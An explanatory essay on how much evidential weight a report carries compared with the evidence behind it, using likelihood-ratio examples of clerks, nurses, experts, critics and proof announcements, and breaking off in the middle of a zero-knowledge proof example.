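If the clerk stopped misreading printouts, his calls would be exactly as strong as evidence as the results themselves, even if he forgot to pass on nine positives out of ten. If he only stopped forgetting, that would strengthen his calls very little.

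If a clerk makes any false reports, the weight of his report depends on the ratio of his rate of true reports to his rate of false ones. If he halved both rates, he would make half as many reports, but each would carry the same weight as before. Schum and Martin similarly found that a witness who sees badly but is very reluctant to testify can be as valuable as one who sees well and is eager to testify. For instance, the eager witness might report the event 90% of the time when it happened and 20% when it didn't, and the reluctant one 9% and 2%.

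In this chain, the call can never be stronger evidence than the test result. The clerk rings about some patients who tested positive, two thirds of whom are infected, and some who tested negative, about 5% of whom are, so at most two thirds of the patients he rings about can be infected. The call's likelihood ratio also cannot exceed h/f, which is 4.5 for the first clerk, because that would be the ratio if the test were perfect. Schum and Martin state this as the rule that a chain cannot be stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is.

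A report's weight also depends on how common the evidence is. Suppose a different test is positive for only 8% of infected patients and 1% of healthy ones. A positive result still has a likelihood ratio of 8, but the first clerk's report of one has a ratio of only 1.2, since nearly all the "positives" he reports are misread negatives. Even if he misreported only 1% of negatives, the ratio would be only 4.3. The rarer the evidence, the more reliable the source has to be, which is one reason to be more careful with a report of an astonishing experiment than of an ordinary one.

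A report can lose more weight each time it is passed on. If the clerk tells a receptionist, who tells the doctor, and the receptionist makes the same two kinds of mistake at the same rates, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.9. One more person brings it down to 1.5. Schum and Martin note an extra difficulty with hearsay in court: the first speaker (B) may never have said anything of the kind, because the second "may have 'put words into B's mouth'". But if nobody in the chain ever makes a false report, the last person's report has a likelihood ratio of 8, however long the chain is.

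### Evidence of known and unknown strength

So far the evidence has been either present or absent, but evidence also varies in strength. A drug trial, for example, can favour the drug slightly or overwhelmingly. Suppose a completely reliable source tells you only that a trial's result has a likelihood ratio of 8 for the claim that the drug works. You should then change your confidence in that claim by exactly as much as if you had seen the result yourself.

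Every possible trial result with a likelihood ratio of 8 is eight times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't. The probability of getting one of these results is therefore also eight times as high, so learning only that the ratio was 8 has a likelihood ratio of 8. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good gives the theorem that learning only the weight of some evidence carries the same weight as the evidence itself. The "weight of evidence" here is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

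The reported number has to be right, and automatic speaker recognition gives a way to check. A speaker recognition system compares two recordings and outputs a likelihood ratio (LR) for the claim that the same person is speaking in both. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) defines calibration as the property that "the LR of the LR is the LR". If the system is calibrated, an output of 20 should come up twenty times as often for pairs of recordings of one speaker as for pairs of different speakers. If it comes up only five times as often, someone who hears "20" from this system should treat it as 5.

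Usually nobody gives you a number. A trusted colleague says that a trial supports the drug, and you know only that the trials he describes in this way are sometimes weak and sometimes strong. Suppose their likelihood ratio is either 2 or 20. To find out what his report is worth, you have to average these, and the correct weights are the ones that would apply if the drug didn't work:

$$\frac{P(R\mid H)}{P(R\mid \text{not-}H)}=\sum_i r_i\,P(r_i\mid R,\text{not-}H)$$

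Suppose your colleague makes 100 such reports about a large group of useless drugs, 90 based on a weak trial and 10 on a strong one. In an equally large group of drugs that work, the weak trials are twice as common and the strong ones twenty times as common, so he makes 180 reports based on weak trials and 200 based on strong ones, or 380 in all. His report is therefore 3.8 times as probable if the drug works (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8).

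This average is easy to get wrong. If you start with a 20% probability that the drug works, you should think it 31% likely, after hearing the report, that the trial was a strong one. If you then use 31% and 69% as the weights, you get 7.5, about twice the right answer. This is too high because those percentages already allow for the chance that the drug works, and strong trials are more common when it does. Averaging on a logarithmic scale with the correct weights gives 2.5, which is too low.

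The report raises your probability from 20% to 49%. If you then read the trial and it is strong, you should multiply your odds by 20/3.8, or 5.3, which raises your probability to 83%. If it is weak, you should multiply them by 2/3.8, or 0.53, which lowers your probability to 33%. Reading evidence that supports the drug can therefore make you less confident in it, because you expected stronger evidence after the report. Both updates are correct, and the average of 83% and 33%, weighted by your 31% and 69% probabilities that the trial is strong or weak, is the 49% you started from.

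The same formula applies to the clerk's call. If a patient is healthy and the clerk has rung, there is a one in three chance that the test was positive, with a likelihood ratio of 8, and a two in three chance that it was negative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. The weighted average is again 2.8. A report that might be false is in effect a report of evidence whose likelihood ratio might be less than 1.

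Good's list attributes a related result to Alan Turing: if a hypothesis is false, the likelihood ratio that an experiment will produce for it averages exactly 1. In the laboratory test, healthy patients get a ratio of 8 a tenth of the time and 0.22 the rest of the time, so the average is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If you learn only that a patient was tested, from a source who would have told you so whatever the result, you have no evidence either way. A false hypothesis also can't often look very good, because a likelihood ratio above x can turn up at most one time in x without pushing the average above 1. Taylor, Curran and colleagues (2020), in *Are low LRs reliable?*, call this limit Turing's rule and use it to predict how often forensic samples will seem to implicate people who didn't contribute to them.

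A reliable source can therefore tell you a lot by giving only a lower limit. A report that the ratio is at least 20 itself has a ratio of at least 20, because its ratio is an average of numbers that are all 20 or more. This depends on the source reporting the experiment whatever it showed, which someone who selects what to display won't do.

### Two reports of the same result

Suppose two clerks ring the doctor separately about the same test, and neither influences the other. As before, each rings 90% of the time if the test was positive and 20% of the time if it was negative, so either call alone multiplies the odds by 2.8. Both clerks ring 81% of the time if the test was positive and 4% of the time if it was negative. Putting these figures into the chain formula gives 0.656/0.117, so the two calls together multiply the odds by 5.6. The second call only doubles the odds because it reports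 the same test as the first, and multiplying 2.8 by 2.8 to get 7.9 would overstate the combined weight of the calls.

The clerks' calls are independent given the test result but not given the patient's health, because they share a cause. In Eder and Brössel's theorem, the factor C would be about 0.7 rather than 1. Renooij (2016), in *Evidence Evaluation*, notes that people often assume independence anyway when they combine evidence.

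The error from multiplying grows quickly with more clerks. Three calls are worth 7.3, but multiplying would give 22. No number of clerks can get past 8, since they can't give the doctor more information than the printout contains. The error is also larger when the sources are more reliable. If each clerk makes false reports only 1% of the time, one call is worth 7.3 and a second brings the total to 7.99, but multiplying would give 53. Schum and Martin observe that a second witness to the same event adds nothing if the first is perfectly credible, but keeps their full value if the first couldn't have seen anything.

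Different facts can overlap too. In one of Schum and Martin's examples, one witness says the defendant was at the scene and another reports finding the defendant's coat there. If you believe the first, the second adds little. To get a redundancy score, they divide the logarithm of the second fact's likelihood ratio given the first fact by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio alone, then subtract the result from 1. If finding the coat has a likelihood ratio of 8 by itself but only 2 once you know the defendant was there, the score is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds.

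They also tested whether people make these mistakes. When subjects judged the weight of a body of trial testimony as a whole, they tended to count corroborating testimony twice, and they often treated contradictory testimony as worthless or even as corroboration. Neither error appeared when the subjects estimated the probabilities for each step and the researchers combined the estimates using the formulas. So the subjects could see how the pieces of testimony were related when asked, but they were bad at combining everything in their heads.

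Someone who has only reports may not be able to avoid the problem even with the formulas. Suppose two accurate colleagues each tell you that a trial favoured a drug, and each trial would have a likelihood ratio of 8. Together the reports have a likelihood ratio of 64 if they describe two independent trials, but only 8 if they describe the same one. If there was an even chance beforehand that your colleagues had read the same trial, averaging as in the last section gives 13, much closer to 8 than to 64. This is because two independent trials will seldom both favour a useless drug, so if the drug is useless and both colleagues report good news, they have probably read the same trial.

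### Acting on a report

The doctor's drug did 3 units of good to an infected patient and 1 unit of harm to a healthy one, and seeing the test results was worth 40 units to her for every 100 patients. If she has only the first clerk's calls, she should treat the patients he rings about. This does 45.6 units of good and 21.6 of harm, so the calls are worth 24 units. If the drug instead did 1 unit of good to an infected patient and 1 of harm to a healthy one, she should treat a patient only if the probability of infection was above 50%. The results would then be worth 8 units, but the calls would be worth nothing, because a call raises that probability to only 41%.

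Whatever the drug, the calls would never be worth more than the results, because a doctor with the printout can always imitate a doctor with the clerk. If the result is positive, she rolls a ten-sided die and pretends that the clerk has rung unless it lands on 1. If the result is negative, she pretends that he has rung only if it lands on 1 or 2. She can then act as the other doctor would, and her patients will do just as well on average. A signal is called a garbling of another if someone could produce it by adding noise to the other without knowing whether H is true. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the garbled signal as independent of the truth given the original, which matches screening off.

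The converse also holds, by Blackwell's theorem. If one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second is equivalent to a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this for choices between two hypotheses in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Others extended the result to more hypotheses, but only for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

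Often neither of two signals is a garbling of the other, and which one is better then depends on the decision. The source whose reports move belief further can be the less useful one. Suppose a careful clerk passes on only half of the positives but never reports a negative as a positive, while a careless clerk passes on every positive but also reports 20% of the negatives as positives. A positive report from the careful clerk has a likelihood ratio of 8, and one from the careless clerk has a ratio of 3. Yet for the original drug the careful clerk is worth 20 units per 100 patients and the careless one is worth 28, because failing to treat an infected patient is worse than treating a healthy one. For the drug that does equal amounts of good and harm, the careful clerk is worth 4 units and the careless one nothing.

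The 1951 paper also shows that knowing the likelihoods is as good as knowing the full data for any decision whose consequences depend only on which hypothesis is true. So a reliable source who gives the doctor only the number 8 has told her everything she needs to decide whether to treat this patient for this infection.

When a source has told you less than that, you may want to look at the evidence too. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) describes the problem that led to the standard result on whether to do so. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined somebody betting on a horse, Eclipse. The bettor can work out the probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given many other relevant facts as well. Ayer asked why the second probability should be a better guide to betting if both are correct relative to their evidence.

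I. J. Good's answer, published in 1967, was a general proof of what was true of the doctor's free test, that looking before choosing never has negative value for someone who updates correctly. Let the possible results be E₁, E₂ and so on, and let U(a | Eₖ) be the expected utility of an act a given the result Eₖ. Then

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a U(a\mid E_k)\ \ \ge\ \ \max_a \sum_k P(E_k)\,U(a\mid E_k)$$

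The left side is the expected utility of looking and then choosing the best act given what you saw, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The two are equal only if one act would be best whatever the result. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved an analogous result in an unpublished note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Torsell also credits Janina Hosiasson with a closely related argument in 1931.

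The theorem also applies after a report. The first clerk rings about 37 or so patients in every 100. If the doctor can look up their printouts, she will avoid treating those whose results he misread, which is worth another 12 units. In the trial example, your colleague's report left you at 49%, and reading the trial would take you to 33% or 83%. If you would prescribe the drug at any probability above 25%, reading the trial can't change what you do, so you may as well skip it, but if you would prescribe it only above 60%, the trial is well worth reading.

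Good assumed that you learn something for certain, but a report often leaves you unsure about the evidence. After the clerk's call, for instance, the doctor should be only 59% confident that the test was positive. Graves proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) that free information still never has negative expected utility for someone who updates on uncertain evidence by Richard Jeffrey's rule. For the doctor, the rule averages the probability of infection given a positive result and the probability given a negative one, weighted by 59% and 41%. This again gives a 41% probability of infection.

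People usually skip the evidence because reading it takes time. A trial report may take an afternoon and a book on free will a month. If a good source has already told you roughly how strong the case is, what you would still learn from reading it may not be worth the time.

### What the evidence is good for besides its strength

Even if a report is exactly as strong as the evidence, you have less than someone who has the evidence, because everything you have depends on the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidence gives the example of a man who tells you that his name is Fritz. If you later learn that he is a pathological liar, you no longer have a reason to believe him. In the same way, if you learn that your colleague invents trials, his report becomes worthless, but someone who has read a real trial can ignore what you have learned about him. She can also check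 the arithmetic, see whether the trial had a proper control group, and tell whether a new report adds anything to what she already has, as in the case of the two colleagues who may have read the same trial.

The evidence may also bear on questions that the source wasn't thinking about. If a report gives only a number for how far a trial supports the claim that a drug works, you can't learn from it whether the drug works in children or harms the liver, although you might from the trial's data. Blackwell's result that the likelihoods are as good as the data doesn't remove this limitation, because it covers only the hypotheses for which somebody has calculated the likelihoods.

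The question can change even if its wording stays the same. The encyclopedia entry discusses how many organisms have features suited to their environments. This once seemed to support the hypothesis that a creator had designed them, and Darwin's theory plausibly reduced that support just by offering another explanation. Someone who had studied the organisms could go back and ask how well each hypothesis accounted for what she had seen. Someone who had only heard, before Darwin, that the features of living things strongly supported design would have had an outdated conclusion that she couldn't revise without asking again.

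### When a report is worth more than the evidence

A report can't be stronger evidence about H than the evidence it describes, provided that the report depends on H only through that evidence. If the source knows something else about H that affects whether she makes the report, her report can be stronger than the evidence she mentions.

Suppose a nurse on the ward passes on the test results instead of the clerk. She reports a positive only when the test was positive. She passes on 90% of positive results if the patient is infected but only 45% if the patient is healthy, because she sends the sample back for another test when the patient looks well. The likelihood ratio of her call is (0.8 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.45), which is 16. This raises the doctor's probability that the patient is infected from 20% to 80%, whereas reading the printout would have raised it to only 67%. Although the nurse mentions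 only the test, her call is also evidence of how the patient looks.

Schum and Martin allow for this by letting a witness's rates of true and false reports depend on whether the defendant is guilty, as well as on whether the event happened. They found that even a slight dependence on guilt can greatly change the testimony's weight. A witness may instead say "I don't remember." If that is true, her answer carries no weight. But if other facts suggest that she does remember and is protecting someone, her answer can be stronger evidence than certain knowledge of the event she was asked about.

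Side routes can also make a report worth less than the evidence, or turn it into evidence against the hypothesis. For example, a doctor may treat visibly ill patients at once, so the nurse rarely calls about their test results. If she passes on 9% of the positive results for infected patients and 90% of those for healthy ones, her call has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lowers the probability of infection from 20% to 17%, even though the test did give every positive result she reports.

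Whether a report can be worth at most as much as the evidence it mentions depends on what else the source knew and whether that influenced what she told you. Someone who merely passes on the result of a trial she came across is like the clerk. An expert who recommends an argument after weighing it against the counter-evidence is more like the first nurse, and her recommendation may be worth more than the argument would be to someone who had read nothing else.

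## What a report adds once the argument has been read

A clerk's call adds nothing for a doctor who has already seen the printout, because almost anyone can read "positive" off it. But an expert's endorsement of an argument can still matter after you have read the argument, because people often misjudge arguments and experts usually know more than the argument contains.

### The geologist and the delinquent

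Yudkowsky defends the first view in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the 2007 essay that the sprinkler example comes from. In another example there, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each tell Arthur something counterintuitive about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim 90% likely and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie then each make a counterintuitive claim about physics and give the best argument they can. David's argument is detailed and has references, while Ernie's needs several leaps of faith, so Arthur again settles on 90% and 10%.

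Arthur now hears full technical cases from Barry and Charles, which are equally good and have references that check out. He also learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials, and may both be physicists or both be clowns. Yudkowsky thinks David should keep a great advantage over Ernie, but Barry should keep at best a minor one over Charles. Knowing how much authority a speaker has doesn't remove the need to hear the argument, but once you know the argument fully, you can learn very little more from the speaker's authority.

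He explains this asymmetry with a causal chain like the one from night to sprinkler to slippery pavement:

$$\text{truth}\ \rightarrow\ \text{quality of the argument}\ \rightarrow\ \text{expert's belief}$$

True claims tend to have good arguments, and experts notice those arguments and change their minds. So an expert's belief is evidence that a good argument exists, which is evidence that the claim is true. Once you know how good the argument is, the expert's belief therefore adds no further evidence for the claim.

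One commenter liked this conclusion but found nothing in the essay to support it. The commenter said you could rearrange some of the words and argue just as plausibly that authority screens off evidence.

The commenter has a point, because the result follows from the order Yudkowsky assumes for the chain. If you swap the last two items, the expert's belief screens off the argument. Some real cases have that order. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and then list three symptoms for a student. She chose the list to fit what she already believed, so a student who knows how confident she is learns little more from it about whether the patient has the disease. Yudkowsky's order is more plausible for Barry and Charles, because Arthur can look up the references himself.

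### What else the expert knows

Even if the argument came first, it screens off the expert's belief only if she has no other grounds for that belief. Yudkowsky stipulates this for Ernie, whose argument contains every step he took and everything he relied on, including any authorities he listened to.

The economist Robin Hanson commented that this hardly ever happens. Only a few technical fields have an audience that could follow a full case with references, and even there people rarely give one. When they seem to, the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but he thought that people generally give authority too much credence when they can partly evaluate the arguments themselves. One reply was that people sometimes give authority too much attention and sometimes too little, with no obvious bias overall. Nobody offered data on whether there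 is such a bias, but Hanson's point doesn't depend on the answer. Another commenter made much the same point about the diagram, saying that its middle item stands for both the argument that convinced the expert and the argument she gave you, which are never quite the same.

The expert may also know of counter-evidence that the argument leaves out. Yudkowsky concedes in the essay that good authorities are more likely to know about any counter-evidence, and that hearing the evidence they took into account doesn't make up for that.

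An expert's report can add a lot even after someone has read the argument. Suppose Arthur is a perfect judge of arguments and has read one with a likelihood ratio of 8, which raised his probability for the claim from 20% to 67%. Suppose also that, among claims with arguments this good, researchers have published counter-evidence against 10% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Arthur doesn't know the literature, but the expert does, and she endorses a claim if and only if there is no published counter-evidence. Her endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and should raise his probability from 67% to 82%. If she declines to endorse the claim, the ratio is 0.1/0.6, and his probability should drop from 67% to 25%.

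Yudkowsky also concedes that few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, so judging a step may require intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. If he and E. T. Jaynes, a physicist known for his work on Bayesian probability, made the same statement about that subject, he thinks you should believe Jaynes slightly more, because fifty extra years of experience must count for something. But a stronger argument can easily outweigh this. Yudkowsky had found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

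The advantage may well be slight when the reader is good enough to correct Jaynes. Most readers aren't.

### A reader who is wrong 30% of the time

Yudkowsky assumes that Arthur can understand the technical arguments, and says that otherwise the arguments are "just impressive noises". Most people reading outside their own field are in between. They can follow an argument but sometimes miss a flaw or see one that isn't there.

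Suppose there are 1,000 claims, 200 of them true, and somebody has written an argument for each. Of the arguments for true claims, 80% are good, compared with 10% of those for false claims, so a good argument has a likelihood ratio of 8. A reader misjudges 30% of good arguments and 30% of bad ones, while an expert misjudges 5% of each. Neither knows anything else about the claims, and their errors are independent given the argument's quality.

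The good arguments support 160 true claims and 80 false ones, and the reader finds 112 of the arguments for true claims and 56 of those for false claims convincing. The bad arguments support 40 true claims and 720 false ones, and he finds 12 and 216 of them convincing, respectively. Of the 396 arguments that convince him, only 124, or 31%, have true conclusions. He is only about 1.8 times as likely to be convinced by an argument if its conclusion is true than if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8.

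Now suppose the expert endorses an argument that convinced him. The likelihood ratio of his verdict and hers together is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.7\times0.95+0.2\times0.3\times0.05}{0.1\times0.7\times0.95+0.9\times0.3\times0.05}=\frac{0.535}{0.08}\approx 6.7$$

which takes him from the original 20% to 63%. Since his own reading accounts for a factor of 1.8, the endorsement multiplied his odds by a further 3.7. If he hadn't read the argument, it would have multiplied them by 5.5. On a logarithmic scale, the endorsement keeps 76% of its weight after he has read the argument.

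| Share of arguments the reader misjudges | Probability after a convincing argument | Probability after the expert endorses it too | The endorsement multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 1 |
| 5% | 58% | 66% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 51% | 66% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 31% | 63% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 20% | 58% | 5.5 |

As Yudkowsky says, a reader who never makes mistakes can ignore the expert's endorsement. But if a reader is wrong half the time, his own judgment of the argument is no better than chance, so the endorsement is as strong evidence for him after he reads the argument as it was before.

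If the 30% reader heard the endorsement first, he would move to 58%. Reading the argument and finding it convincing would then raise him only to 63%. For him, the expert's opinion nearly screens off his own reading, as in the commenter's rearranged version of the essay. If the expert rejects an argument that convinced him, he should drop from 31% to 8%, well below where he was before he read it.

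An error rate of 5% may be too low for experts. In *A Reply to Botting*, Mizrahi (2019) argues that appeals to expert opinion are weak, because studies of expert performance suggest that an expert's judgment doesn't make a claim significantly more likely to be true. If the expert in the example also misjudged 30% of arguments, her endorsement would be weak evidence whether or not the reader had seen the argument. It would multiply the odds by only 1.8 for someone who hadn't read it, and by 1.7 for the reader who had.

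An expert's endorsement is also weaker evidence if she and the reader miss the same flaws. If every bad argument that fools her also fools him, her endorsement multiplies his odds by 2.7 instead of 3.7.

All of this requires the reader to know roughly how often he is wrong, and another of the essay's commenters doubted that people know this. Someone who thinks he misjudges 5% of arguments but actually misjudges 30% will treat the endorsement as worth 1.4 when it is worth 3.7.

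### Whether a judgment replaces the evidence for it

The calculation ignored everything about the argument except that it convinced the reader. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) examines the idea that rational people should always treat their evidence this way. On this view, once you have made a rational judgment based on some evidence, the fact that you made it screens off the evidence. This roughly reverses Yudkowsky's view.

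The thesis has some appeal. If other people know that you are rational and well informed, your judgment is evidence for them, so it seems it should be evidence for you too. But you based the judgment on your evidence, so if you count both, you count the same evidence twice. Letting the judgment replace the evidence avoids this double counting, but as Weatherson notes, so does letting the evidence screen off the judgment.

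Weatherson thinks that several prominent views in epistemology depend on the thesis that judgments screen off evidence. One is the Equal Weight View of disagreement, which says that if an epistemic peer disagrees with you, you should give their opinion the same weight as your own. For example, an agnostic who gives God's existence a probability of 50% and an atheist who gives it 10% should both move to 30%. If you and a peer have the same evidence, but you judge that a claim is true and your peer judges that it is false, the two judgments may cancel out. But you still have the evidence, and if it does favour the claim, you have a reason to keep believing it. You might even use the evidence to conclude that your peer has misread it this time. Weatherson argues that the Equal Weight View can rule this out only if the judgments have screened off the evidence. Similarly, a reader who can point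 to the line where an argument fails may have reason to conclude that an expert who endorsed it made a mistake.

One of Weatherson's arguments against the thesis is about a doctor, Helen, who has been on duty for twelve hours. Doctors in the story are usually too cautious by then, but Helen is immune without knowing it. She concludes that a patient should probably have 100 micrograms of a certain drug. But the drug would harm him under some realistic explanations of his symptoms, which further tests would rule out. If her judgment were all that counted, she could reason that the drug seems probably right to her, that doctors in her state are too cautious, and that she should therefore prescribe it without the tests. Weatherson calls this "a horrible breach of good medical practice".

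It would be, but the case is about what Helen should do. A defender of the thesis could say that her duty of care requires the tests no matter how confident she should be. Weatherson appeals to the same duty when he discusses a doctor who has been awake for 36 hours. He thinks this doctor may be right to keep believing a correct diagnosis, but should still have someone check it before acting on it.

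His other main argument is a regress. If your judgment replaces your evidence, you will presumably make a second judgment based on the first. By the same reasoning, the second replaces the first, a third replaces the second, and you end up with no evidence.

You could try to stop the regress by allowing only judgments that you would still make after taking into account that you had made them. Weatherson replies with a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. When the fan's credence that a team will win is x, the credence he ought to have is

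$$y = x+\frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{50}$$

Under this formula, a fan who is 75% confident should instead be 73% confident. The formula changes every credence except 0, 1/2 and 1. This has the absurd consequence that the fan could never think a much stronger team was likely, but not certain, to win.

The remaining option is to stop at the first judgment. Weatherson sees no good reason to stop there rather than at the evidence, but the case of the 30% reader suggests one. His second judgment, that the claim is 31% likely, follows from his first by arithmetic, so it adds nothing. His first judgment doesn't follow from the argument in the same way, because he gets arguments wrong. He can be certain that the argument convinced him without knowing whether it is good.

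How often he goes wrong depends on the argument, though. Weatherson imagines a basket containing two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. Even someone who has made mistakes with simple sums should believe it contains four pieces of fruit. An error rate averaged over all kinds of arguments is a poor guide to one as easy as this, and you have to look at the argument to see how easy it is. You may also remember which step you weren't sure about. So you still need the argument after you have judged it, if only to decide how far to trust your judgment.

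In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects the Equal Weight View in favour of the Total Evidence View, on which both the original evidence and people's judgments of it count. He accepts that some disagreements call for equal weight. If your thermometer reads 68 degrees and mine reads 72, and they have been equally reliable in the past, neither of us should favour our own, because the two readings are all the evidence we have. But two jurors who disagree about a verdict have also heard the trial, so on Kelly's view what they should believe depends on what they heard in court as well as on their disagreement.

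This is a better fit than either screening thesis for a reader who has both the argument and an expert's endorsement of it. He should rely almost entirely on the argument if it is a short calculation he can do himself, and mostly on the expert if it is forty pages of unfamiliar statistics.

### Arguments that survive their critics

An expert can also give you information about an argument by trying to refute it and failing. Stuart Armstrong claims in his LessWrong post *The failure of counterarguments argument* that such failures can be stronger evidence than the content of the argument.

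Suppose three critics attack an argument that convinced the 30% reader. If the argument is bad, each critic has an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, and the reader can recognise a real flaw when someone points it out. A good argument always survives, and a bad one survives one time in eight. If this one survives, the reader should multiply his odds by 3.0, which takes him from 31% to 58%. His own reading multiplied them by 1.8, so Armstrong's claim is true for him. It would be false for a perfect reader, who would learn nothing from the critics.

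The objections to Armstrong's post were mostly about who decides that the critics have failed. Armstrong claimed that *if you judge* that the critiques have failed, you should become more confident in the argument. A commenter asked whether this also applied to a creationist whom nothing could convince. Somebody replied that no evidence would move such a person anyway, and that the failure of counter-arguments is weak evidence, which should sway reasonable people a little. The response was that everyone thinks they are reasonable.

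The creationist would dismiss all three critiques whether they were right or wrong. Because critics always seem to him to fail, their apparent failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't make him more confident. An unbiased reader can have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the critics always publish something, and the 30% reader misjudges 30% of their critiques too. If all three critiques seem to him to fail, he should multiply his odds by 1.9 rather than 3.0, which raises his probability to only 46%.

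A commenter suggested showing the argument, the rebuttal and the reply to the rebuttal to someone who wasn't already convinced, and having them decide whether the rebuttals worked, much as a judge does in a debate between two AI systems. This would deal with the creationist's bias, but an impartial judge may still misjudge 30% of the critiques.

Armstrong's claim also applies only where experts have seriously tried to refute the argument. A book may have had no critical replies because nobody could find a flaw in it, or because no expert thought it worth reading.

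## Proofs and arguments one knows of but has not read

Most evidence gives you a new fact about the world, but an argument needn't. For example, you might wonder whether 8,051 is a prime number. It isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and about 40% of numbers that size that pass those three tests are prime, so 40% is a sensible starting probability. Then somebody points out that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Your probability should drop to zero, although everything in the argument already followed from what you knew about multiplication.

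Standard probability theory cannot represent this. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and it requires that if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. A reasoner who met these conditions would be logically omniscient. It would already know every consequence of its beliefs, so a purely deductive argument from premises it accepted would never change its mind. It also could not calculate the likelihood ratio, because that requires the probability of seeing the factorisation if 8,051 is prime, and an omniscient reasoner gives that condition probability zero. The statistician Leonard Savage noted in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

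### What a reader learns from a deductive argument

Ian Hacking answered this in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) by counting a claim as possible for you if you don't know it to be false. You can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because you haven't put the two together. So "8,051 is prime" is possible for you until you see the factorisation, and you can give it a probability of 40%. The argument then works like other evidence, by eliminating a possibility.

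In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity gives the correct rate at which Mercury's orbit shifts, which is slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. This seems to support general relativity, but astronomers had known the rate for decades, and learning what you are already certain of changes no probabilities. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber proposed that people learned a logical fact in 1915, namely that the theory implies the observation. He adds a sentence "T implies E" to the reasoner's language for each theory T and observation E, and lets it have any probability between 0 and 1. His main constraint is that T and "T implies E" can't both be true while E is false. Learning "T implies E" can then raise the probability of T even if E was already certain, but later writers needed further assumptions to guarantee that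 it would.

Garber's account suits reports well, because you can learn the sentence "T implies E" by doing the calculation or by being told. If Einstein had sent a physicist a postcard saying that the figure had come out right, and she trusted him, she would have learned the same sentence he did.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, concerns how such probabilities should change as a reasoner keeps computing. It treats the probability the reasoner gives a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly lists theorems, and trading programs look for mispriced shares. The reasoner meets the paper's criterion if no trader that computes its trades efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this criterion. In the long run, it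 learns to give a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a digit of π that is too remote for it to compute, and it gives high probabilities to easily listed families of theorems well before anyone proves them. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and because its guarantees concern the long run, they don't determine what probability anyone should give a particular conjecture today.

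A deduction can also be evidence for something it doesn't prove. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have verified this up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The LessWrong post *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* discusses an oddity that the AI researcher Paul Christiano found in such cases. A weak reasoner is surprised by each new even number that works, so it quickly gains confidence in the general claim. A stronger reasoner can deduce the easy instances itself, so it gave them probability 1 from the start and learns nothing from them. To gain confidence, it has to do the extra work of checking harder ones.

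The post's author thinks this is right, because the strong reasoner knows other reasons why the easy instances hold, and those reasons explain away the instances as evidence for the general claim. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if you found a different reason for each of the first few instances, and the reasons were unrelated, it would start to look like a coincidence that the instances were all true, and the general claim should become more probable. The commenter seems right about Goldbach's conjecture, because deducing that 8 is 3 + 5 doesn't explain why 10 and 12 should also be sums of two primes.

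### Reports of proofs

If a claim has a proof, it is true, at least given the axioms. So a proof can't be misleading in the way a drug trial can, and the only thing to doubt about a report of a proof is whether the report is right.

That doubt can still be large. Suppose you think a conjecture 20% likely, and that if it is true there is a 10% chance that somebody has proved it by now. Mathematicians announce 90% of the real proofs, and if there isn't a proof, there is a 1% chance that somebody announces a mistaken one. By the formula used for the clerk's phone calls, an announcement has a likelihood ratio of

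$$\frac{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.01}{0.01}=9.9$$

and raises your probability to 71%. If mistaken announcements were ten times rarer, the ratio would be 91 and you would go to 96%. As with the clerk, almost all that matters is the rate of false reports. To someone who couldn't follow the proof anyway, the report is worth as much as the proof.

### A proof that reveals nothing

Cryptographers have found a way for someone to show that they have a proof without revealing any of its content, and the chance that a false claim will be accepted can be made as small as you like. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, and Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson devised the best-known example soon afterwards. It uses a graph, a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. Alice claims that she can colour every point red,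 green or blue so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Bob wants to check this, but Alice doesn't want to show him the colouring.

1. Alice shuffles the three colours at random. For example, everything red becomes blue, everything blue becomes green, and everything green becomes red.
2. She writes the new colour of each point on a slip of paper, locks each slip in its own box, and puts the boxes in front of Bob.
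3. Bob chooses an edge at random.
4. Alice unlocks the two boxes at its ends. If they contain the same colour, Bob has caught her cheating.
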